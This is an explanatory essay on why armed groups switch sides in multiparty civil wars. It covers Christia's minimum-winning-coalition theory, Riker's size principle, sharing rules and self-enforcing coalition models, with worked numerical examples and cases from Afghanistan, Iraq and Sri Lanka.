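# Why armed groups switch sides in civil wars, and the theory of the smallest winning coalition

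## What it means for an armed group to switch sides

Many civil wars have more than two sides. A government may face several rebel movements at once, while militias and breakaway factions fight for their own goals. Each armed group has to decide which of the others to fight and which to help, and those decisions often change during the war. The most drastic change is side-switching, when an armed group stops fighting alongside one party and starts fighting alongside that party's enemy.

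Northern Afghanistan went through two such changes within days in May 1997. The Taliban, the Islamist movement that had taken Kabul late in 1996, were pushing north against the Northern Alliance, the coalition that defended the region. Abdul Malik Pahlawan, an Uzbek leader in that coalition, agreed to share power with the Taliban, who then marched into the city of Mazar-i-Sharif. Two days later, according to MIT News' *How civil wars evolve*, Malik realized that the deal would give his group less power than he had hoped. He joined two other ethnic groups in the area, and together they drove the Taliban back in a bloody battle.

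Afghan commanders had been switching sides for years. In the war that followed the collapse of the Soviet-backed regime in 1992, the Uzbek general Abdul Rashid Dostum first allied with the Tajik commander Ahmad Shah Massoud and then fought him. The Hazara leader Abdul Ali Mazari fought the Pashtun commander Gulbuddin Hekmatyar before allying with him. Fotini Christia describes both cases in the opening pages of *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars* (2012), which draws on two years of field research in Afghanistan and Bosnia and a comparison of 53 wars. The switches changed neither the ethnic differences between the commanders' followers nor the memory of the fighting, so these alone don't explain why sworn enemies become allies within months.

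Switching sides can affect how a war ends. In a set of reviews of Christia's book (McAllister, Mampilly and colleagues, 2013, *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 2*), Costantino Pischedda gives the example of Iraq's Anbar province, where local rebels left their ally al-Qaeda in Iraq and sided with American and Iraqi forces. He regards this as a key turning point, after which insurgent activity fell steeply in the province and the rest of the country.

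### The terms

A multiparty civil war has at least three armed parties able to ally with or fight one another. Christia counts a conflict as a civil war if it pits armed groups against the government of a sovereign state and has caused at least 1,000 battle deaths in total. She excludes "minor armed conflicts", those with between 25 and 1,000 deaths, partly because deadlier wars are more likely to involve many armed groups. Using Christia's data, Oppenheim, Steele and colleagues (2015) report in *True Believers, Deserters, and Traitors* that multiparty wars made up a third of all civil wars between 1816 and 2007 and have become more common. They also last 2.2 times as long as other civil wars, according to a statistical model in the appendix to *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars*. This doesn't necessarily mean that extra parties prolong a war, since a long war also gives new groups time to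 form and arm.

Two groups can share an enemy without being allies. *On-side fighting in civil war* (Schulhofer-Wohl 2020), a study of the Syrian war, describes a range of relations between groups on the same side. At one end, they plan and fight together as allies. Further along, they only avoid undermining each other. At the far end, they fight each other while both remain at war with the common enemy, which the study calls on-side fighting. For example, the Eritrean Liberation Front and the Eritrean People's Liberation Front both fought the Ethiopian government for Eritrean independence, but they also fought each other.

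An alliance shift is any change in who is allied with whom. If two allied rebel movements start fighting each other, their alliance has shifted, even if neither has any dealings with the government. It is side-switching only if one of them joins the side they had both been fighting. Treating the two terms as the same causes much confusion in the figures on side-switching.

A switch also usually takes two decisions, because someone has to accept the newcomer. Pischedda, in the reviews by McAllister and colleagues, distinguishes two groups leaving their old coalitions to form a new one from a rebel group going over to an existing government. He thinks the second case can be described in terms of supply and demand, since the rebels must want to leave and the government must want them. An attack on an ally is the exception, because one group can do that alone.

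Fractionalization is a split within an armed group, or its takeover by one of its own factions. In Christia's account, a faction may leave and join an opposing group, leave and fight on its own, or stay and seize the leadership. The factions usually exist before the war, formed around local leaders with a regional base or around an old quarrel over who should command. The same event can be both fractionalization and side-switching. In 2004 the eastern commander of the Tamil Tigers, the rebels fighting for a separate Tamil state in Sri Lanka, broke with the leadership and aligned his faction with the government.

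Relative power is a group's military strength compared with that of the other groups, which researchers measure by troops or territory, for example. A group can lose relative power without losing any fighters if a rival grows. Relative power changes fastest when fighters desert to the enemy. Christia quotes the reporter Dexter Filkins, who described how the Taliban might have four thousand soldiers one day and two thousand the next, with the Northern Alliance larger by about the same number it had lost. When two thousand men switch sides like this, the gap between the two armies changes by about four thousand.

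Two further terms, from the study of relations between states, describe which side a group joins. A group balances when it joins the weaker side to stop the stronger one from winning, and bandwagons when it joins the stronger side for safety or a share of the gains. If the Taliban were the stronger side in May 1997, as their capture of Kabul and their offensive suggest, then Malik bandwagoned when he joined them and balanced when he turned against them two days later.

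His second thoughts also illustrate the commitment problem, in which a strong party cannot make a believable promise not to exploit a weaker one later. During the war, the strong party has reason to treat its partner well because it needs the partner's help. Afterward that reason is gone and no outside authority can enforce the old bargain, and the weaker partner can foresee this. Researchers had mostly used the idea to explain why rebels refuse peace agreements with governments. Christia applies it to allies, who may fear winning together almost as much as losing. This fear is central to her theory that groups seek the smallest alliance able to win.

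### Groups and individual fighters

When an armed group switches sides, its leader makes the decision and takes the organization along. A fighter who deserts to join the other army also changes sides, but his reasons may have little to do with his commander's. Oppenheim and colleagues studied individual fighters' decisions by surveying former combatants in Colombia. They distinguished guerrillas who had joined the right-wing paramilitaries from those who had demobilized, which meant leaving the war in return for government benefits. They compared both groups with guerrillas whom the army had captured, as a stand-in for those who stayed. Fighters' reasons for joining and their later experiences affected whether they left. For instance, those who had joined out of ideological conviction were less likely to leave, unless their group strayed from its own principles. These reasons can apply whichever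 alliance a fighter expects to win the war.

When a leader switches sides, the followers have to decide whether to come. Zachariah Mampilly, who was in eastern Sri Lanka when the Tigers split, reports in the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues that fighters fled the breakaway faction in substantial numbers, many eastern Tamils stayed loyal to the original movement, and the two camps killed each other. He describes a similar pattern in southern Sudan, where many southerners from smaller ethnic groups remained with the main rebel army after their own commanders had aligned with the government in Khartoum. A group may therefore bring less power to its new side than it took from the old one. Otto (2018), in *The Grass Is Always Greener?*, treats this as a coordination problem inside the group, which needs enough cohesion to switch as well as a motive.

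### How common switching is

Christia counted alliance shifts and fractionalization (splits and takeovers) in 53 multiparty civil wars. Forty-five of the wars (85 percent) had at least one alliance shift, and 27 (51 percent) had three or more. Fractionalization was about as widespread, occurring in all but six wars. In the average war, 46 percent of the original groups went through a split or takeover at least once.

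Counting each war equally, the average rate was about 0.33 alliance shifts a year, or one every three years. Dividing all the shifts by all the years of war gives longer wars more weight and lowers the rate to 0.25, or one every four years, so shorter wars must have had higher rates on the whole. Giving more weight to wars with more groups barely changes the figure for fractionalization, which becomes 48 percent.

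One shift every three or four years, across all the groups in a war, is much less frequent than the switching Filkins reported in Afghanistan, where men might change armies from one day to the next. Part of the difference is that he was describing bands of soldiers, while Christia counts alliances between whole groups. Her list may also leave out wars in which alliances shifted more often. Mampilly was surprised that it omits the twenty-year war between the Sudanese government and the southern rebels, which he considers a model case of frequent alliances and splits. Adding one war to the 53 would not change the averages much, but they do depend on which conflicts a researcher includes.

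Christia uses these figures to argue against the idea that ethnicity, religion or language determines who allies with whom. Such differences hardly change in the few years of a war, so alliances based on them should be stable, but alliances change often. The inference is sound, but Mampilly and Paul Staniland, another contributor to the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, both object that hardly any scholar holds the view she is refuting. A high rate of change is also not enough to show that relative power is the cause, since money and foreign pressure can change just as quickly.

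More than 25 percent of major armed groups changed their alignment with the government between 1989 and 2007, according to *Capturing group alignments* (Otto, Scharpf and Gohdes, 2020). Earlier studies had generally assumed that a group is either for the government or against it for as long as it exists. The figure comes from the Government and Armed Actors Relations Dataset (GAARD), which covers all major armed groups in that period. It records when each group fought with the government, fought against it or had no relationship with it, along with the date and manner of every change.

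This 25 percent is a share of groups, while Christia's 85 percent is a share of wars, so the gap between them does not mean that they disagree. In a war with ten armed groups, a single change of partners puts the war among her 45, even though nine of the groups may never have moved. Her sample also includes only multiparty wars with more than 1,000 deaths, which are the wars with the most potential partners.

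The larger difference is in what counts as a change. In an imaginary ten-year war, a government faces three rebel groups, A, B and C. In the third year A and B, until then allies, start fighting each other while both keep fighting the government. In the sixth year C stops fighting the government and keeps to itself. A count of alliance shifts would include one, the break between A and B, for a rate of 0.1 a year. Under GAARD's scheme, A and B have not changed, because both still oppose the government, but C has moved from opposition to no relationship, so one rebel group in three has changed its alignment. Both methods therefore find a change, although no group has switched sides.

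Neither source gives the frequency of side-switching in the strict sense. Leaving breakaway factions aside, a group cannot join its ally's enemy without an alliance shift, so by Christia's count at most 45 of her 53 wars can have had a switch of this kind. In GAARD, the share of groups that crossed directly from one side to the other may well be below the 25 percent, since that figure also includes groups that only began or ended a relationship with the government. It leaves out rebels who changed partners among themselves. In earlier work on the same years, Otto used a narrower measure, closer to the everyday meaning of switching sides, which covers moves between fighting for the government and fighting against it. It too is limited to switches that involve the state.

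Armed groups change partners often enough, on any of these measures, that a theory that assumes fixed sides will get many civil wars wrong. It is harder to establish why groups switch. In *Why Factions Switch Sides in Civil Wars*, a study of Sudan, Seymour (2014) points to material gain and military help in local struggles, while Christia points to the balance of power in the war as a whole. Another question is whether a group that is ready to switch joins the stronger or the weaker side.

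## Why the smallest winning coalition pays best, and when it holds together

William Riker, an American political scientist, set out the idea that partners should want the smallest alliance able to win in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962). He drew mostly on parties and elections, and Christia later applied the idea to armed groups. The winners of a political contest divide the gains among themselves. Once a coalition is strong enough to win, another partner adds nothing to the gains but still expects a share.

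### Riker's size principle

Riker took his framework from the theory of games with many players, which the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. He called his result the size principle. Damiani (2026) traces its two versions in *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"*. In the mathematical version, only minimum winning coalitions form, which have just enough power to win. In the version for real politics, people build coalitions "just as large as they believe will ensure winning and no larger".

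The mathematical version depends on four conditions. One is that the game is zero-sum, meaning the prize is fixed and whatever one side gains the other loses. Riker knew that much of politics is different, since people stay in political systems even when they lose particular decisions. He thought the condition plausible for elections and for conflicts that the participants see as all or nothing.

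The players must also be rational, which for Riker meant that they try to win. He rejected the more common assumption that politicians want as much power as possible, because he found it vague and poorly supported. He didn't need to assume that everyone tries to win, since he argued that political institutions reward those who do.

Players must also be able to make side payments, meaning a leader can attract partners by offering them something, such as money. Riker counted threats of reprisal as side payments too. Martin Shubik, a game theorist who reviewed Riker's manuscript for Yale University Press, objected that a threat is part of a player's strategy and may leave the person who gives in with very little. Lastly, players must have perfect information, so that no one recruits extra partners by mistake or as insurance.

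In a simple example, three players have powers of 3, 4 and 5, and the prize is control of a government. Any coalition with more than half of the total power of 12 takes the whole prize, and everyone else gets nothing. No player can win alone, but any two can win together. The players with powers of 3 and 4 form the minimum winning coalition, {3,4}, because their combined power of 7 is the smallest winning total. The other pairs have 8 and 9, and all three players together have 12.

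Political scientists also use the term "minimal winning coalition" for one that would lose if any member left. All three pairs are minimal in this sense, but only {3,4} has the smallest total. The difference affects how well the theory fits the evidence, because the looser definition is much easier to satisfy.

### Sharing in proportion to power

Players can't tell which alliance is best for them until they know how the partners will divide the prize. The sociologist William Gamson assumed in *A Theory of Coalition Formation* (1961) that people expect each partner to demand a share in proportion to the resources it brings. In the example, a player's share is its own power divided by the total power of its coalition.

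| Coalition | Total power | Player 3 gets | Player 4 gets | Player 5 gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {3,4} | 7 | 43% | 57% | 0 |
| {3,5} | 8 | 37.5% | 0 | 62.5% |
| {4,5} | 9 | 0 | 44% | 56% |
| {3,4,5} | 12 | 25% | 33% | 42% |

Players 3 and 4 each do best by allying with the other. Player 5 would most like to ally with player 3, but player 3 does better with player 4. The strongest player is left out because it would claim the most from any alliance it joined.

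Gamson's rule also prevents disagreement about which coalition is best. A player's own power is the same in every coalition, so its share is largest in the coalition with the least total power. If two coalitions overlap, every player who belongs to both prefers the smaller one. *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation* (Jandoc 2016) shows that other sharing rules can leave players in disagreement about which coalition should form.

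It's less clear why players would accept the rule. If they can bargain freely, player 5 can offer player 3 half of the prize, which beats the 43 percent from player 4. Player 4 can then raise its own offer, and the bidding can continue indefinitely. Since any two players can win, player 5's extra power doesn't make it a more useful partner than player 3. Gamson avoids this problem by assuming that everyone already expects the same split, whereas Riker allows the bidding. Predicting {3,4} therefore requires both Gamson's rule and Riker's principle. Riker considered players of unequal weight, but as Damiani notes, he returned to equal weights when he analyzed how coalitions form.

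### Can an extra partner pay to stay?

Riker's argument was weaker as mathematics than as an insight about politics. Morgenstern reviewed the manuscript for Princeton University Press and advised against publishing it, writing that even its outline of game theory was "full of misunderstandings and gaps". Shubik supported publication at Yale because he found the idea imaginative, though he thought Riker relied too heavily on the zero-sum assumption.

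The political scientist Robert Butterworth raised the first major objection to the principle itself in 1971. Riker had assumed that an oversized coalition would throw out its extra members. Butterworth asked why those members wouldn't pay to stay. Damiani's *The Development of Positive Political Theory*, a later chapter of the same history, works through Butterworth's example, a zero-sum game with five equal players. A coalition of three wins 30 from the other two, a coalition of four wins 20 from the fifth, and all five together win nothing because there is no one left to take from.

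In a coalition of four, each member gets 5. If three of them expel the fourth, each of the three gets 10 and the fourth loses 15. The three gain 15 in total from the expulsion, but the fourth is 20 worse off, so it can offer each of them 6 to let it stay. The three then have 11 each instead of 10, and the fourth loses 13 instead of 15. All four prefer this to the smaller coalition, although Riker's principle rules it out.

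Riker replied that Butterworth had in effect created a three-player coalition worth 33, when the rules of the game made it worth 30. Under the bribe, the fourth and fifth players lose 13 and 20, or 33 together, but in opposition they would lose only 30 together. The fifth player could therefore offer to take a loss of 17.5 if the fourth left the coalition and took a loss of 12.5, and both would be better off. So the bribe is open to a counteroffer, as are most arrangements in a game where any player can make a new offer.

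Kenneth Shepsle, a political scientist who had trained under Riker's influence at Rochester, argued in 1974 that both men had discussed which coalitions were in equilibrium without choosing a formal definition of a stable outcome. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's definition doesn't settle how large the winning coalition will be, because coalitions of different sizes can produce the same payoffs. In the five-player game, it allows any outcome in which three players gain 10 each and the other two each lose between 10 and 20, for a total of 30. One such outcome is 10, 10, 10, –10 and –20. The three winners could produce it by themselves, but so could a coalition of four whose last member accepts a heavy loss to stay.

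Shepsle then used a stricter test based on objections. A player may object to its share by pointing to another coalition in which it and its new partners would do better. The objection fails if the player it threatens can answer with a counteroffer. In the five-player game, the only outcomes that passed were those in which a coalition of three split its gains equally and the two losers split their losses equally. Shepsle still thought minimum winning coalitions were unstable in general. Bargaining would push coalitions toward the minimum size but would not keep them there.

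Richard McKelvey and Richard Smith found technical errors in Shepsle's argument and offered a simpler one in 1975. They required every subgroup within a coalition to receive at least as much as it could win by itself. Butterworth's coalition fails this test because two of the players who took the bribe and the one who paid it have 11 + 11 – 13 = 9 between them, but would have 30 if they expelled the remaining member. McKelvey and Smith proved that, for a broad class of games, a coalition that passes the test is either a minimum winning coalition or contains members who would do just as well outside it.

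This is the strongest defense of the size principle, but it assumes that a subgroup can keep what it wins. In the three-player example, players 3 and 4 together get 58 percent of the prize in an alliance of all three and could take 100 percent by expelling player 5. The larger alliance should therefore break up by McKelvey and Smith's test, but whether it would depends on what players 3 and 4 can expect from each other afterward.

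### Uncertainty and the evidence for small coalitions

Riker expected many coalitions to be larger than the minimum, because real players don't have perfect information. Damiani describes Riker's example of a contest with 101 players, in which 51 are enough to win. Two blocs have 48 loyal members each, and five players belong to neither. Each bloc needs three of the five but can't be sure who will accept an offer, so Riker concluded that it should make offers to four or five.

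Suppose a bloc needs three of five players, and each accepts an offer with a probability of 80 percent, independently of the others. If the bloc approaches only three, it gets all of them 51 percent of the time. If it approaches all five, it gets at least three 94 percent of the time, but often ends up with one or two more than it needs. Riker's general hypothesis was that the worse the information, the larger the coalitions. He didn't show that extra offers are always the best use of a bloc's money, however, since it could instead make more generous offers to three players.

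The hypothesis makes the principle more realistic but harder to test, because one can always explain an oversized coalition by saying its leaders were uncertain. Riker proposed looking at cases where leaders must have known they had more support than they needed, to see whether they tried to shed some of it. His main example was the Democratic-Republican Party, which had almost no opposition in the United States after the War of 1812. Andrew Jackson took office in 1829 with a coalition that nearly everyone claimed to belong to, and in Riker's account Jackson drove some members out and confronted his opponents. Riker found the same pattern in the 1850s, after the Whig Party collapsed, and at the end of Reconstruction, the period after the American Civil War. But he picked these cases himself, and each has other explanations. For example, a party with no rivals may split because its members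 disagree about policy.

Parliamentary cabinets allow a more systematic test, since researchers can count the seats each party brings and the ministries it receives. *Aspects of Coalition Payoffs in European Parliamentary Democracies* (1973), by Eric Browne and Mark Franklin, compared seats and ministries in thirteen European democracies from 1945 to 1969. The results fit Gamson's rule well, as a party's share of its coalition's seats accounted for about 85 percent of the variation in its share of the ministries.

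The size principle does worse at predicting which governments form. Michael Laver and Norman Schofield, in *Multiparty Government* (1990), classified postwar European governments that formed when no party had a majority. About 40 percent were minimal winning coalitions, even by the looser definition. Nearly a quarter included more parties than they needed, and more than a third were minority governments, which held fewer than half the seats. A minority government can survive if the opposition parties can't agree on a replacement, so winning doesn't always require a majority of seats. Parties also care about policy, so a party may prefer a larger coalition of like-minded partners to a smaller one with an opponent.

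Laboratory games leave out policy, so players have only power and the prize to consider. In *An Experimental Study of Coalitions in the Triad* (1957), Edgar Vinacke and Abe Arkoff had groups of three play a board game. Each player's weight determined how fast they moved, and two players could combine their weights and agree on how to split the prize. With weights of 4, 3 and 2, any two players could beat the third, as in the example above, and the two weakest allied in about two-thirds of the games. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, the strongest player could beat the other two combined, and no alliance formed in about two-thirds of the games.

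These results closely fit the prediction for {3,4}. But the experimenters made alliances binding, so the weaker partner didn't have to worry that the stronger one would take the whole prize after they won.

### When no one can enforce the bargain

Cabinet partners also have some protection. A party that loses its ministries keeps its seats and can help bring down the government. Riker saw such enforcement as part of politics, since institutions bind people to their agreements. But his theory takes enforcement for granted. Peter Ordeshook, also a political scientist of the Rochester school, later summarized the criticism that such theories leave out how partners enforce their agreements. According to Damiani, researchers responded in the 1980s by modeling bargaining step by step, so that players keep an agreement only if it is in their interest at each stage.

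Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, apply this idea to rulers who answer to no court or electorate. They published a later version in 2008 as *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*. In their model, players can't commit to a division of the prize or to keeping a partner. A ruling coalition must be strong enough to defeat any challenger and also self-enforcing, meaning that no subgroup is both able and willing to throw out the other members.

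The definition uses a threshold called α (alpha), which is at least one-half and less than one. Within a coalition Y, a subcoalition X is winning if

power of X > α × power of Y.

When α is one-half, a subcoalition needs just over half of the coalition's power to expel everyone else. A coalition is self-enforcing if it has no smaller subcoalition that is both winning and self-enforcing. This definition refers only to smaller coalitions, so one can start with single players and work up to larger coalitions.

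A single player is always self-enforcing, because it has no partner to throw out or be thrown out by. In a pair, one player is normally stronger. When α is one-half, the stronger player can throw out the other, because it has more than half of the pair's power, and then rule safely alone. So a pair is self-enforcing only if its members are exactly equal, and any small change in their relative power would end it.

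This is why {3,4} fails. After players 3 and 4 have expelled player 5, player 4 has 57 percent of the remaining power. It can then expel player 3 and raise its share of the prize from 57 to 100 percent. This is the simplest form of the commitment problem, since player 3 would get nothing no matter how the two had agreed to divide the prize.

When all three players are present, any two have more than half of the total power of 12, so they can expel the third. But the weaker member of each pair knows that the stronger member would then expel it. Player 3 refuses to help player 4 expel player 5, because its share would rise from 25 to 43 percent and then fall to zero. For the same reason, player 3 won't help player 5 expel player 4, and player 4 won't help player 5 expel player 3. No player has enough power to act alone, so {3,4,5} survives.

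The larger coalition is therefore stable because the smaller coalitions inside it are unstable. Acemoglu and colleagues regard this as the model's key insight, and it reverses McKelvey and Smith's conclusion. Players 3 and 4 could win more by themselves, but player 3 can't count on keeping any of it. Acemoglu and colleagues infer that three-person juntas should be more common than two-person juntas.

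Riker's reason for keeping coalitions small still applies in this model, but only to coalitions that can last. If the full set of players is not self-enforcing, the ruling coalition is the one with the least total power among the self-enforcing coalitions strong enough to win. Under proportional sharing, its members all prefer it to any larger coalition.

### A stronger fourth player

The result changes if a player with a power of 10 joins. The total is now 22, so a coalition needs more than 11 to win. Player 10 can't win alone. It could win with any one partner, but it would be stronger than that partner and could then expel it. It could also expel any two partners, because it would have more than half of the coalition's power: 10 of 17 units in {3,4,10}, 10 of 18 in {3,5,10}, and 10 of 19 in {4,5,10}.

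Players 3, 4 and 5 together have 12, enough to win. They already form a self-enforcing coalition, so none needs to fear the others once player 10 is gone. They exclude player 10, the strongest, and divide the prize 25, 33 and 42 percent. If all four had shared it, player 10 would have taken 45 percent.

In this case {3,4,5} is also the minimum winning coalition, because its total power of 12 is lower than the 13 of {3,10}. A rule that minimized the number of partners instead of total power would select player 10 and a single ally, the kind of alliance in which the ally is least safe.

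If the fourth player has a power of 13 instead, it has preponderance, meaning that it is stronger than the other three combined, whose power totals 12. Player 13 wins alone, so it has no reason to share. The other three are still willing to combine against it, but they would lose.

A fourth player with power between 5 and 12 is excluded and gets nothing, but above 12 it gets everything. A strong player that is still growing therefore has a reason to hide its strength until it passes 12, and the others have a reason to act before it does. The basic model allows neither, because everyone's power is fixed and known. Riker had already noticed that a dominant player makes coalitions unnecessary, and he limited the weight a single player could have so that his theory would still apply.

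### Short-sighted players

Everything so far depends on players looking ahead. If player 3 considers only its next payoff, it helps to expel player 5, because its share rises from 25 to 43 percent. Player 4 then expels player 3 and rules alone. If player 10 is there at the start, the same thing happens with one more step. Players 3, 4 and 5 expel player 10, players 3 and 4 expel player 5, and player 4 then expels player 3. In both cases, one of the weaker players ends up ruling alone.

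Short-sighted players reach one-man rule from any starting point when α is one-half and no two coalitions have exactly equal power. In a coalition of three or more, the members other than the weakest always have more than half of the power, so they can expel it and divide its share. In a coalition of two, the stronger can expel the weaker. There is always a profitable expulsion until one player remains. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin returned to this question in a 2009 article, *Do Juntas Lead to Personal Rule?*

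An experiment can measure how far ahead people look. Jandoc ran a simplified coalition game in the laboratory, in which some players started with short-sighted strategies. With experience, players became more strategic and behaved more as the theory predicts. This supports the idea that people can learn to foresee betrayal. It also suggests that inexperienced players may not foresee it, and a player who loses everything after one mistake can't use the lesson in a later round.

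### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that attackers lose nothing when they expel a partner, which makes betrayal look more attractive than it often is. Suppose instead that each attacker loses the equivalent of 12 percent of the prize. In the game with player 10, player 3 would raise its share from 14 to 25 percent by helping to exclude the strongest player, but that gain of 11 points is now smaller than the loss from fighting. Players 4 and 5 can't win without player 3, so player 10 stays in the coalition. If the losses are even larger, pairs can last too. Player 4 gains 43 percent of the prize by expelling player 3, so it would leave player 3 alone if it would lose more than that in the fight.

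The size of the advantage needed to win also matters. Suppose a subcoalition needs more than 60 percent of the power, perhaps because it is easier to defend than to attack. In the game with players 3, 4 and 5, the pair {3,4} has only 58 percent of the total and can no longer expel player 5. But {4,5} has 75 percent and can expel player 3. Player 5 has just 56 percent of the new pair's power and can't expel player 4, so the two strongest players rule together and the weakest gets nothing.

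The model also assumes that players can add up their power and that everyone knows the total. But two allies who coordinate badly may be weaker than the sum of their forces. Errors in estimating power matter most near a threshold. For example, players 3 and 4 can restrain player 5 as long as its power is below 7, but if its power is really 8, it already has preponderance. Winning can also change the balance of power. In a version of the model where players gain power from the resources they win, Jandoc finds that in some cases, without further restrictions, no rule for choosing coalitions can guarantee that they will last.

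Finally, a player who has been thrown out cannot return. {3,4} is so dangerous for player 3 because it has no one left to ally with when player 4 attacks. If player 5 could return after its defeat, player 3 could threaten to join it, and player 4 would have a reason to treat player 3 better.

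## How the argument is applied to civil wars

Christia's theory combines Riker's reason for keeping a coalition small with the fear that a stronger partner will turn on its allies after victory. She assumes that armed groups want to be on the winning side and to hold as much political control as possible after the war. They also want to survive as independent organizations. In her reply to the reviews by McAllister and colleagues, she treats this survival as part of winning, so a group that helps defeat the enemy but then loses its army to an ally has not won.

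### Why a weak partner leaves a winning alliance

Suppose three groups are fighting over a government, and the side with more military power wins. A has 45 percent of the total power, B has 30 percent and C has 25 percent. A and B are allies. Together they have 75 percent, so they should win easily, and if they divide political control in proportion to their power, B will get 40 percent of it.

But B faces the commitment problem, because A will have the larger army once C is beaten and may not keep to that division. Christia warns that the weaker partner may then face violent purges and political subordination. B can avoid this by switching to C's side. B and C together have 55 percent, enough to beat A. B would be the stronger partner, with a claim to about 55 percent of political control. The war will last longer, but B may prefer that to an early victory as A's junior ally.

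C is now in B's former position, since it is weaker than its partner and has only B's word for what will happen after the war. If B grows stronger, C has a reason to look for another ally. Christia therefore expects alliances to keep changing unless one group can win the war by itself. In *A Theory of Warring Group Alliances and Fractionalization in Multiparty Civil Wars* (2012), the second chapter of her book, she argues that a good reputation doesn't help much, because even a partner that has kept its promises so far may break them when it becomes strong enough to gain from doing so.

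Wars between states suggest that armed groups have reason to fear their allies after a shared victory. According to *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power*, in 12 of the 26 coalitions that have won wars since 1815, at least two members later went to war with each other. Armed groups in a civil war may be in more danger than allied states, because they are competing to rule the same country. The same study finds that a powerful defeated enemy can keep the winners together.

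### How battlefield losses split groups

Alliances can also change because of what happens inside a group. Christia argues that the subgroups within an armed group hold together better than allies do, since they trust each other more, favor their own people and have established ways of punishing disloyalty. Victories strengthen these ties by convincing local leaders that they are on the winning side, while defeats weaken them, especially because some subgroups usually lose more men or territory than others. A local leader whose forces have suffered most may doubt that his subgroup will survive, and the group then tends to split along older regional or leadership lines.

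A split within one group can change the balance of power in the whole war, so the other groups have to reconsider which coalition can win. Suppose B has allied with C, and a faction with a third of B's strength turns against B's leaders. If the faction joins A, A's share rises from 45 to 55 percent and A can defeat everyone else. If it fights alone, B and C are left with 45 percent, the same as A, and the faction's 10 percent can decide the war. If it stays and seizes the leadership, B nominally keeps its 30 percent but fights less well while the turmoil lasts.

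The split in the Tamil Tigers may be an example, although Mampilly raises it as a criticism of Christia in the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues. He reports that Tamils from eastern Sri Lanka supplied more of the troops and suffered much higher casualties than northern Tamils, but did not have an equal place in the leadership. Christia replies that such unequal losses are a cause of splits in her theory. The case fits the theory but doesn't show that the losses were decisive, because Mampilly also mentions the easterners' resentment at their treatment and the incentives the government offered their commander.

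### Identity as a justification

Christia gives identity a large role in how groups form and almost none in how they choose allies. In her account, leaders first choose an ally for reasons of power, then justify the alliance by pointing to something their group shares with the new ally but not with the enemy, such as a religion, language or ideology. For example, if a group shared a religion with one neighbor and a language with another, its leaders would talk about faith when they allied with the first and about language when they allied with the second. Christia thinks leaders do this because fighters respond more strongly to an appeal to identity than to an open calculation of power.

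Besides the frequency of alliance shifts, Christia points to the timing of these justifications. New stories about friends and enemies appear around the time of a switch and disappear at the next one. This is good evidence that the stories don't cause the switches, but weaker evidence that identity has no effect. Leaders might rule out some allies from the start because no story would persuade their followers to accept them.

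As noted earlier, Mampilly objects that Christia was attacking a view hardly anyone held. He also questions the order of events, arguing that a group's identity and its relations with other groups shape each other continuously, so there is no single moment when a leader makes a choice and then invents a reason. Christia answers the first objection by naming scholars, such as Chaim Kaufmann and Roger Petersen, who treat ethnic identities as firm once a war has begun. But as she describes it, their work is about whom people attack and whether the opposing sides can cooperate, which is close to a theory of alliances but not quite one. She answers the second objection by saying that a theory should be judged by its logic and by how much it explains.

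Staniland asks why identity should matter within armed groups if leaders care only about power. An armed group is itself a kind of alliance between subgroups, and Christia takes its existence for granted. In the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, Christia replies that every theory has to take something as given, and that to overturn her findings a critic would have to name a factor that affects both how groups form and whom they later ally with. Staniland doesn't name one, but a group's home region might qualify, because it affects whom a leader can recruit and which other armies are close enough to help or attack him.

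### When a group joins the stronger side

Christia sums up her argument by saying that groups will side with the winner if they have a credible guarantee that the winner won't strip them of power afterward. But she also expects groups to join the weaker side to balance the distribution of power, which seems to be the opposite prediction.

A group can balance against the stronger side and still join the winning one if it is strong enough to decide who wins. When B leaves A for C, it joins the weaker side, since A has 45 percent of the power and C has 25, but B's support makes that side the winner. If A had 55 percent, B would gain nothing by balancing, because B and C together would lose.

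As long as the other groups could combine to defeat the strongest one, its weak allies have reason to leave it. When they can't, they must choose between defeat and whatever terms the strongest group offers, and Christia expects them to bandwagon by joining it. She limits this prediction to cases where outright military victory looks likely.

Her rule about guarantees doesn't fit these last cases well. A's promise to share power is less believable when A has 55 percent than when it has 45, because A can then win without B. Groups that join at this stage accept having no guarantee because they expect to do even worse by resisting.

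B therefore also has limited time to leave. If A is gaining ground, B must go before A passes 50 percent. No one can observe that point in a real war, so a group can leave too early or too late. In May 1997, Malik may have joined the Taliban too early, while other forces in northern Afghanistan could still help him drive the Taliban out.

Alliances should shift more often when power is divided more evenly among the groups. In an evenly balanced war, a small gain or loss can change which coalitions are able to win. If a government has 80 percent of the power and two rebel groups have 12 and 8, the government can lose several points and still be stronger than both together. Christia therefore expects more shifts in wars with a weak government, like Lebanon's, than in wars with a strong one, like Guatemala's. She also expects more shifts where groups split more often.

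It is less clear how any group gains preponderance if the others always combine against the strongest. Mutual distrust among the weaker groups may allow it, as may outside help. Christia attributes the Taliban's victories largely to Pakistan's support. In the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, Staniland asks why that support worked for the Taliban when it had failed for Hekmatyar, whom Pakistan had backed earlier. He thinks it was largely because the Taliban could expand without fragmenting. If he is right, resources alone don't determine a group's strength, because some groups are much better than others at turning them into military power.

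### The risks of a narrow majority

Pischedda first objects that a party with 51 percent of the votes has won an election, but an alliance with 51 percent of the military power may have years of fighting ahead of it. Christia accepts that a minimum winning coalition takes longer to win than a larger one. Pischedda argues that she overlooks that a longer war costs more and leaves more time for a group to split or an outside sponsor to change its policy.

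A coalition with little power to spare is also easier to overturn. B and C lead A by 55 percent to 45, so if a faction with 5 percent of the power crossed from B to A, the two sides would be equal. The alliance of A and B could lose the same faction to C and still have 70 percent. Christia's own findings strengthen this objection, because splits and takeovers were common in the 53 wars she studied, so an alliance that plans to last until victory should expect such losses. Riker had already argued that uncertainty leads people to recruit more partners than they need.

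In her reply to McAllister and colleagues, Christia says that a group must compare what it would lose by fighting on with what it would lose by winning as the weaker partner. Since a stronger ally may destroy it after the victory, she concludes that the group will lose less by continuing the war in many circumstances.

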